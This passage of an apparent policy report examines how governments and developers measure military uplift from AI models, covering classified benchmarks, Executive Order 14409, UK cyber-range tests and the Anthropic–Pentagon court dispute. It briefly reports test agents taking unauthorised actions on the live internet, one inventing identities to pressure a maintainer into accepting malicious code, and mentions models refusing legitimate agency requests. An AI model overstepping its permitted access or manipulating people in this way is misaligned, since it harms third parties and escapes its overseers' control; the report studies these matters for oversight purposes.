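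Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that a central tester could become a bottleneck, that companies could train their models to do well on its benchmarks, and that it might adopt a narrow, state-centred view of security. The tester's small budget makes the bottleneck a serious concern. Gupta and Reddie's definition covers systems that reduce the skill, time or resources an attack requires, but their benchmarks would not measure that reduction, and neither does Anthropic's study.

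Developers can test a model without its filters, while outsiders often test the filtered product. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in the middle of nine briefs, including every brief in one scenario. With those nine excluded, the model scored about the same as Opus 5. An outsider who saw only the lower score that includes them could mistake the filter's effect for a lack of ability. Developers can also spot misuse in their own records, as Anthropic did in Yemen.

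But a developer also chooses the tasks, the rival models and the publication date. Anthropic used its results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in computing power and for more research on the safety of downloadable models, which compete with its own. Its figures may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether other tasks would have made the Chinese models look better or worse.

Publishing the drone tests in full, as Scale AI did with its planning scenarios, would let others check them but could give armed groups a ready-made tool for practising. A secure public facility would avoid that problem. Developers could give it unfiltered models before release, as some already give CAISI models with reduced safeguards. The facility could then run the same drone tasks on all of them. A developer whose own tests gave a worrying result could still restrict the model without waiting for the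 facility to finish.

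## Tests against classified benchmarks and threat information

Even if a public facility ran Anthropic's drone tasks on every company's models, it might still not know how well a particular armed group already builds drones. A government might know this from intercepted messages, captured equipment or informants. Using such secret information to set the baseline can change an uplift figure more than improving the test would.

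### How secret information changes the answer

Suppose an armed group wants guidance software that keeps working when the target jams GPS. Testers recruit programmers who match what the public knows about the group, and 35 per cent of them succeed with a model's help. Public evidence suggests that the group would succeed 20 per cent of the time without the model. An intelligence agency that has read the group's design files puts the success rate without the model at 32 per cent.

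uplift on public evidence = 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points

uplift on secret evidence = 35 − 32 = 3 percentage points

A developer might well block the capability for everyone based on the first figure, but the second implies that a block would inconvenience thousands of ordinary drone programmers and hardly slow the group down.

The second calculation assumes that the group would still score 35 per cent with the model. If the group is more skilled than the testers thought, it may also do better with the model. If it would reach 47 per cent, the uplift is 15 points again. An agency that corrects only the baseline can therefore understate uplift, so it should ask the testers to repeat the experiment with more skilled programmers.

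Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If the agency estimates the group's chance at anywhere from 24 to 34 per cent, the uplift could be from 1 to 11 percentage points, and reporting only a single figure of 3 would hide that uncertainty.

An answer that looks harmless can also be dangerous for reasons that only secret information would reveal. Suppose a second group asks a model for software that makes its drones' batteries last longer, and the program does this by flying them at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 80. A reviewer at the developer would see ordinary battery management and put the military uplift at about zero. But the radar at a nearby airbase filters out anything slower than 50 kilometres an hour, to avoid tracking birds, and only its operators know this. If the slower drones get through 60 per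 cent of the time instead of 20, the model has raised their success rate by 40 percentage points, which neither the group nor the developer expected. The air force could respond by adjusting the radar, which may be quicker than restricting every model that can write battery-saving software.

Sharing a classified baseline is hard because a single number can reveal it. A developer that knows the 35 per cent figure and is told that the uplift is 3 points can subtract to find the baseline. If the baseline leaked, the group could guess that somebody had read its files. Even saying that the uplift is below 5 points reveals that the baseline is above 30 per cent. The agency could share only a verdict, but the developer would then have to take it on trust.

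### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the classified hacking benchmark, the threshold for covered frontier models and the voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer may also ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The developer and the government may then choose together which trusted partners get early access, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

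Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, on the designation that developers cannot refuse: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the NSA cannot benchmark a model it has no access to, so in practice an unreleased model avoids the label until its developer cooperates or starts selling it.

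The order bars mandatory licensing but leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The review period was a compromise. An earlier version of the order set it at 90 days, but Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. A month is probably enough to run a fixed set of hacking problems, but the biology trial that measured how much AI helped novices in a laboratory took eight weeks.

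The order concerns what models can do, but does not mention a baseline or specify whose uplift matters. Few organisations know more about foreign hackers than the NSA, which can use that knowledge when it sets the threshold. But a model's score on a secret set of hacking problems does not show how much it would add to what a Russian intelligence unit or a teenager can already do.

### What has happened since August

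The White House announced on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies sent representatives to Washington to review what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft, so it was unclear whether the framework was finished.

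*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House could therefore publish the rules for taking part without revealing any test questions. It had not done so by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the administration could use it to hide corruption.

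It is also unclear whether any model has gone through the process. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing on classified networks. The government had seen some unreleased models before the framework existed. It worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

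In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the same day that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Once such a model is public, the NSA can download and test it without anyone's permission. But by then it cannot be withdrawn, so the exclusion removes early testing from the models that need it most.

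The order does not cover conventional weapons, so there would be no reason to treat a model as a covered frontier model if it guided drones perfectly but was poor at hacking.

### Other tests by governments

The civilian testing body CAISI has a longer record than the NSA's programme. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI signed agreements with three more companies that month, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

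AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the May agreements let CAISI test models in classified settings, so its staff could in principle compare a model with a classified baseline. Its tests concentrate on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not require public reporting or include every frontier developer. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

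The best precedent for sharing secrets with a developer involves nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from innocent ones about reactors or nuclear medicine. Anthropic's engineers used the list, which was at a classification level they could work with, to build a classifier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in early tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

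This arrangement split the work sensibly. The government decided which knowledge was dangerous, and the company, which understood its own model, built the filter without learning how to design a bomb. Doing the same for drones would be harder. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to shape a plutonium core, but farmers, film crews and rescue teams all need flight software. There is also no equivalent of the NNSA for conventional weapons, and knowledge of what makes a drone dangerous is scattered among armies, arms makers and intelligence agencies.

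The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes more of its work public. In December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). The network's designers considered likely attacks, had its security reviewed and planted no deliberate way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs.

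AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of the models. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", and Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes it as the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

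Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not break into fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network attack simulation but scored only 52 per cent at evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so alert defenders might have stopped some of AISI's runs. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

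Whether Astra deserves its rating depends partly on how closely a test network resembles a real power company's, and government specialists can help make it realistic. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, when it built its harder ranges. The centre's specialists presumably drew on experience of attacks they cannot discuss in public, but AISI could still publish the main results. The NSA could advise on a public American test in the same way and keep a separate secret test for the most sensitive targets.

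Even then, the British result would not show how much the models would help a foreign intelligence service. The service may already be able to enter such networks, in which case a model mainly saves it time and staff. Only an agency that watches that service could judge how much the models help it.

### What secrecy costs

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers also can't train their models to pass a test they have never seen.

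Outsiders cannot check the threshold. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, the auditor that found weaknesses in export control. If the NSA designated one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, nobody outside the process could tell whether the reason was technical or political. By contrast, regulators of medicines and cars publish their criteria, and courts can review their decisions. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the public cannot scrutinise the "quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

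The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. The NSA has also reportedly been trying out Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks, which gives it a reason to want such models to exist.

Developers may learn too little to fix a problem. Agencies need only share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Hickok notes that engineers without security clearances might not see the results. Suppose a benchmark covers ten hacking skills and a model crosses the threshold because of just one, attacking the controllers that run water pumps. If the NSA tells the developer only that the model crossed the threshold, the developer must either restrict all ten skills, including those that defenders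 need, or guess which one matters. An engineer who knew which skill it was might quickly restrict that one alone.

Classified testing can also create security risks, both from attackers and from the models being tested. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. In August, AISI disclosed that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Such actions could have done serious harm if the test had contained real weaknesses in a real network.

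### Models that never leave the company

The order's 30-day period ends with a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never be reviewed. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls such systems "undisclosed models". The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until four months later. Safe Superintelligence, founded by one of OpenAI's co-founders, has never released a model.

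A model that only a company's staff can use gives outsiders no uplift while it stays inside the company, but Helen Toner warned that an adversary could obtain it or staff could misuse it. Defenders would then have had no time to prepare. The order lets developers ask about "models under development", but the institute says it is unclear whether this involves government testing, or at what stage.

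The institute offers three remedies. The government could extend the voluntary programme to undisclosed models, require leading companies to hand over any new model that matches or exceeds their best, or have them report regularly on what their internal models can do. Extending the programme would be easy, but it would not cover companies that chose to stay out. A requirement would apply to every leading company, though the president would need a source of legal authority other than the order. It would also be awkward to apply, because the institute wants scores on the classified benchmark to trigger disclosure, and a developer cannot tell whether its model has reached the triggering score unless someone runs the classified test.

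Reporting avoids much of this difficulty. Under the institute's version, a company might file monthly reports on its benchmark scores, the computing power it devotes to internal models and any security weaknesses it has found. The NSA could then ask to examine the few models that looked worrying. The institute expects similar processes to be needed for biological weapons and other dangers. Adding drone guidance would take little effort, because Anthropic has already shown how to score it. The reports would also reach officials months before the findings of a misuse investigation could.

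### Sharing the answer without the secret

If some of a developer's staff had security clearances, the NSA could tell them why a model crossed the threshold. Defence contractors have worked this way for decades. But research by the America First Policy Institute suggests that over half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, who generally cannot hold American clearances. A cleared engineer who knew about the radar that ignores slow drones would also struggle to act on that knowledge, because asking colleagues to block advice on flying slowly would make them wonder why. Clearances would therefore help most when the fix would not arouse suspicion, as with retraining a model to refuse a whole category of attack.

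Government liaisons inside companies could see new models before they are disclosed. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons in leading laboratories. When they spotted a major advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release, and the government would pay the company for lost sales. Elbaum's aim is military advantage. The Pentagon wants a head start because rivals can train cheaper models on a public model's answers. Such a liaison would look for capabilities the military could use and might have little interest in helping the company restrict them.

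The same idea would work better with staff from a testing body that does not buy models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each one stays, to keep them from growing too close to the operator. CAISI could place people in laboratories on similar terms, though its small budget would not pay for many.

Sanitised test sets would reach more developers than clearances or liaisons. An agency would take its secret test, replace the sensitive details with invented ones of similar difficulty, and give the new version to companies. The guidance test might use a made-up jammer instead of the one an enemy fields. To check the substitute, the agency would run both versions on a range of models. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on both, developers could use the sanitised version for routine checks and save the classified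 one for models close to the threshold.

Sanitising would not protect some secrets. A test that rewarded drones for flying below 50 kilometres an hour would reveal the radar's weakness to anyone who studied the scoring, but removing that reward would make the test miss the danger. Companies would also learn the sanitised questions over time, so the agency would have to keep replacing them. The NNSA's list of warning signs suggests that the method can work when a secret can be turned into a description of what to watch for.

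None of these measures would let the public check the NSA's threshold. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres which already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, review the evaluation standards. These centres have the necessary staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would partly answer Scale AI's complaint about early access.

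Reviewers of this kind could catch a badly designed test or a threshold that made no sense. They would be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors most of the centres on the federation's list. Their reports on a classified test would probably be secret too. An annual public statement of how many models the NSA had tested, how many it had designated and how often the reviewers disagreed would show whether the programme was operating and would reveal very little to an adversary.

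## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about what a single customer, the US military, may do with a model it has bought, whereas Executive Order 14409 is about hacking skills that could spread to anyone. The Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for every legal purpose without further limits from the vendor. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. Neither side measured how much Claude adds to anyone's military capability. The dispute is evidence about who controls a state's own use of AI, which is only one of the four decisions that people group together as judging military uplift.

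### The contract before the dispute

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its files show no supply chain concerns about the company before the dispute became public.

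Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to a rule that covered all suppliers.

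### Reliability and values

From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei gave two kinds of reasons for the limits, which require different evidence.

Anthropic argued, among other things, that Claude could not do the work safely. It told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. It also warned that a model carrying out surveillance might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running its operations.

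Tests could settle much of this, but Lin's order mentions Anthropic's training and testing without giving error rates, so an outsider can't tell how far Claude fell short. Even good figures would leave part of the question open. Suppose a model that chooses targets without human approval recognises military vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time. In 1,000 strikes, it would hit the wrong vehicle about 20 times. The developer can measure the error rate but has no special knowledge of what determines whether 20 mistakes are acceptable: the laws of war, how often soldiers make the same mistake, and what happens if the army holds its fire.

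Anthropic also argued that abandoning the limits would erode its founding purpose and "contradict our deeply held values". In an essay published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies. He also told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company called AI not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Better models would weaken the first objection, because a more accurate model is safer in a weapon, but strengthen the second, because it is also better at watching a population. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit one day without contradicting itself, while no test result would give it a reason to drop the surveillance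 limit. A legislature has a much better claim than a company to decide on surveillance.

The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should trust the military to obey it. The department did not really contest the claim about reliability. Its argument answers the worry about values only if the law is adequate, and it doesn't answer the worry about reliability, since a lawful weapon can still malfunction.

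### From the ultimatum to the designations

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

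Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem to rest on different assessments, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implied that the department could not afford to lose it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

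Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

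The formal paperwork came afterwards, under both section 3252 of the military code, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court (2026), Hegseth made the determination under the 2018 law on 3 March, but the company did not receive it until 19 March. Anthropic had gone to court ten days earlier.

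Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, which he completed on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the negotiations because the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, used the talks for its own publicity and questioned how the military was using Claude. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

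### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

The warning about sabotage in battle turned out to have no technical basis. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The model does not change on its own. Updating it means installing an entirely new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test first.

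Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration of 17 March but dropped it a week later. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivering it. Other software suppliers could do that too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

These facts also show how weak Anthropic's own limits were. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them by technical means or see directly what the military asked Claude to do. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an agency had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic might have found out only from a leak. It could then have sued or refused to supply the next model, but the installed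 copy would have kept working.

To find out whether a customer is keeping to the terms, a supplier with so little information more or less has to ask. An Anthropic executive questioned one use of Claude during a military operation, in a conversation with another of the department's software suppliers. The record does not show what the question was about. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael could not point to any attempt to stop it. The memo still cited the question as evidence that the company was hostile. A supplier that reads the memo will probably ask fewer questions, and its contractual limits will then constrain the customer even less.

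The "approval role" also looks smaller in the record than in the memo. Michael later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. This is probably the closest the record comes to the private veto that critics describe. An officer who ignored the requirement would have breached the contract, but the model would still have worked. The requirement could still have slowed down an officer who wanted to follow the rules, which is a good reason to settle exceptions in advance.

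A model can also refuse a request because of its training or built-in safeguards, without any action by its maker. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. For an army, such refusals are a more realistic danger than a vendor using a hidden switch to disable the model. An army can check for them before deployment by testing the model on the kinds of requests soldiers will make.

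### What Judge Lin decided

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting against it.

On retaliation, Lin had to decide whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and she concluded that it would not. The two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government also conceded that it would have feared secret tampering whatever the contract said. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the terms on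 27 February.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read the law as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and not a company that states its terms openly. The Secretary must also explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters.

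She also found that the risk assessment came from the wrong official, which bears on who should judge military AI. The department's own regulations require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time. The rule existed to keep those jobs apart, because a buyer who is losing an argument over terms is badly placed to judge whether the seller is a security threat.

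The government's other conduct made its fears hard to believe. After the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the court that under the section 3252 designation a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic might poison its models, using one to write that software seems no safer than installing the model in the system.

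Lin's ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The order against dealing with Anthropic was the most threatening part of the dispute for other businesses, and the government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded the constitutional powers of a president.

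The day after the ruling, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief for the government in the other case. The uncertainty is real, but the department could have removed it by buying from someone else, without calling Anthropic an adversary or telling contractors to shun it.

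### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered that case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

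On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the 2018 law and the Constitution.

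| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain law |
| Other orders under review | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban for contractors | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused contract terms |
| Risk from Anthropic | No sound reason to expect sabotage | A risk for the Secretary to weigh |
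| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An American company with a security clearance fits "any person" far more easily than "adversary". But the 2018 law also requires a risk of manipulation, and critics doubt that an open refusal counts as manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

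The courts also disagreed about the facts, and the wording can't explain that disagreement. As the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates, the majority traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. The refusal and the speech came within a few days of each other, and the same public statement announced the refusal and criticised the government. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, including a president's order that the housing finance regulator and the veterans' department stop using Claude. That order looks much more like punishment than one covering only military systems would.

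The judges disagreed most over how much evidence a security judgement needs. Lin looked for a concrete reason to think Anthropic would tamper with its models and found none, while the majority was willing to let the Secretary act on uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could together be enough for the Secretary to act. According to Reuters, Katsas wrote in the ruling of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

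An army does have to worry about that prospect, but that is a reason to test every supplier's models for unwanted refusals. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company's models are more likely to shut down than others. The two contractual limits could not shut anything down. If unpredictability alone made a supplier a risk, the department would also have to exclude the companies that replaced Anthropic. The majority's argument therefore has to rest mostly on distrust, which Lin thought the government had invented after the event.

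At the May hearing, Henderson had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she dissented on the grounds that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to side with the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

### What the rulings leave in place

For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling still blocks the ban covering all federal agencies, the order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. A company that makes parts for fighter jets can therefore use Claude in its accounts department, but the military can stop the company from putting Claude into a military system.

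On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

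In the other case, the government appealed the temporary injunction that Lin issued in March to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule, and the appeal was still on hold in late August. Lin's final ruling has since replaced the injunction, so the government would have to appeal the final ruling to overturn it.

Other suppliers have to plan around both decisions. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a company a supply chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty. The group had supported Anthropic in court, and its members sell to the government. Its worry is still reasonable, because although Lin protected a company's right to criticise the military's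 terms in public, neither court protected its right to keep the contract while insisting on its own terms.

Refusing could cost a developer a lot of money. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. A smaller company that could not afford to sue in two courts might have given in by the deadline.

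### What rival companies accepted

The dispute tested in practice the objection that refusing is pointless because a rival will supply the same thing. Hegseth told Amodei in advance that other vendors would accept the Pentagon's terms, and he was right. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI had already been willing to allow all lawful uses.

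OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place. In principle, software that reliably blocked a use would be a stronger limit than Anthropic's contract, which only prohibited it, but software that the customer could switch off would be worth much less. Outsiders would need to see the design and the contract to know which kind the military accepted.

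A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and senior officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and 149 former judges also filed in support. In all, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The briefs show how worried these groups were, but they don't measure public opinion, because the filers chose to take part.

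The objection is therefore largely right about access. Anthropic kept its model out of the two uses but could not stop the military from finding a supplier without the same contractual limits. The refusal still caused difficulty for the military, because replacing Claude was slow even though rivals were ready to sign.

Whether Anthropic's refusal reduced harm depends on how the department responds to the warning. In a hypothetical case, Claude would pick the wrong target in 2 per cent of autonomous strikes and a rival's model would do so in 4 per cent. If the military simply switches models, the refusal doubles the number of mistaken strikes. If the military instead treats the refusal as a sign that language models are not ready, and keeps a human in charge until one passes a demanding test, the refusal prevents most of the mistaken strikes. Anthropic could not control which of these happened,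 but the department could, as could Congress by requiring such a test of every supplier.

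## The US export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over what the military could do with Claude. The export order is probably the clearest case so far of a state judging that a model could help foreign militaries and restricting access to it against the developer's wishes.

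### Eighteen days in June

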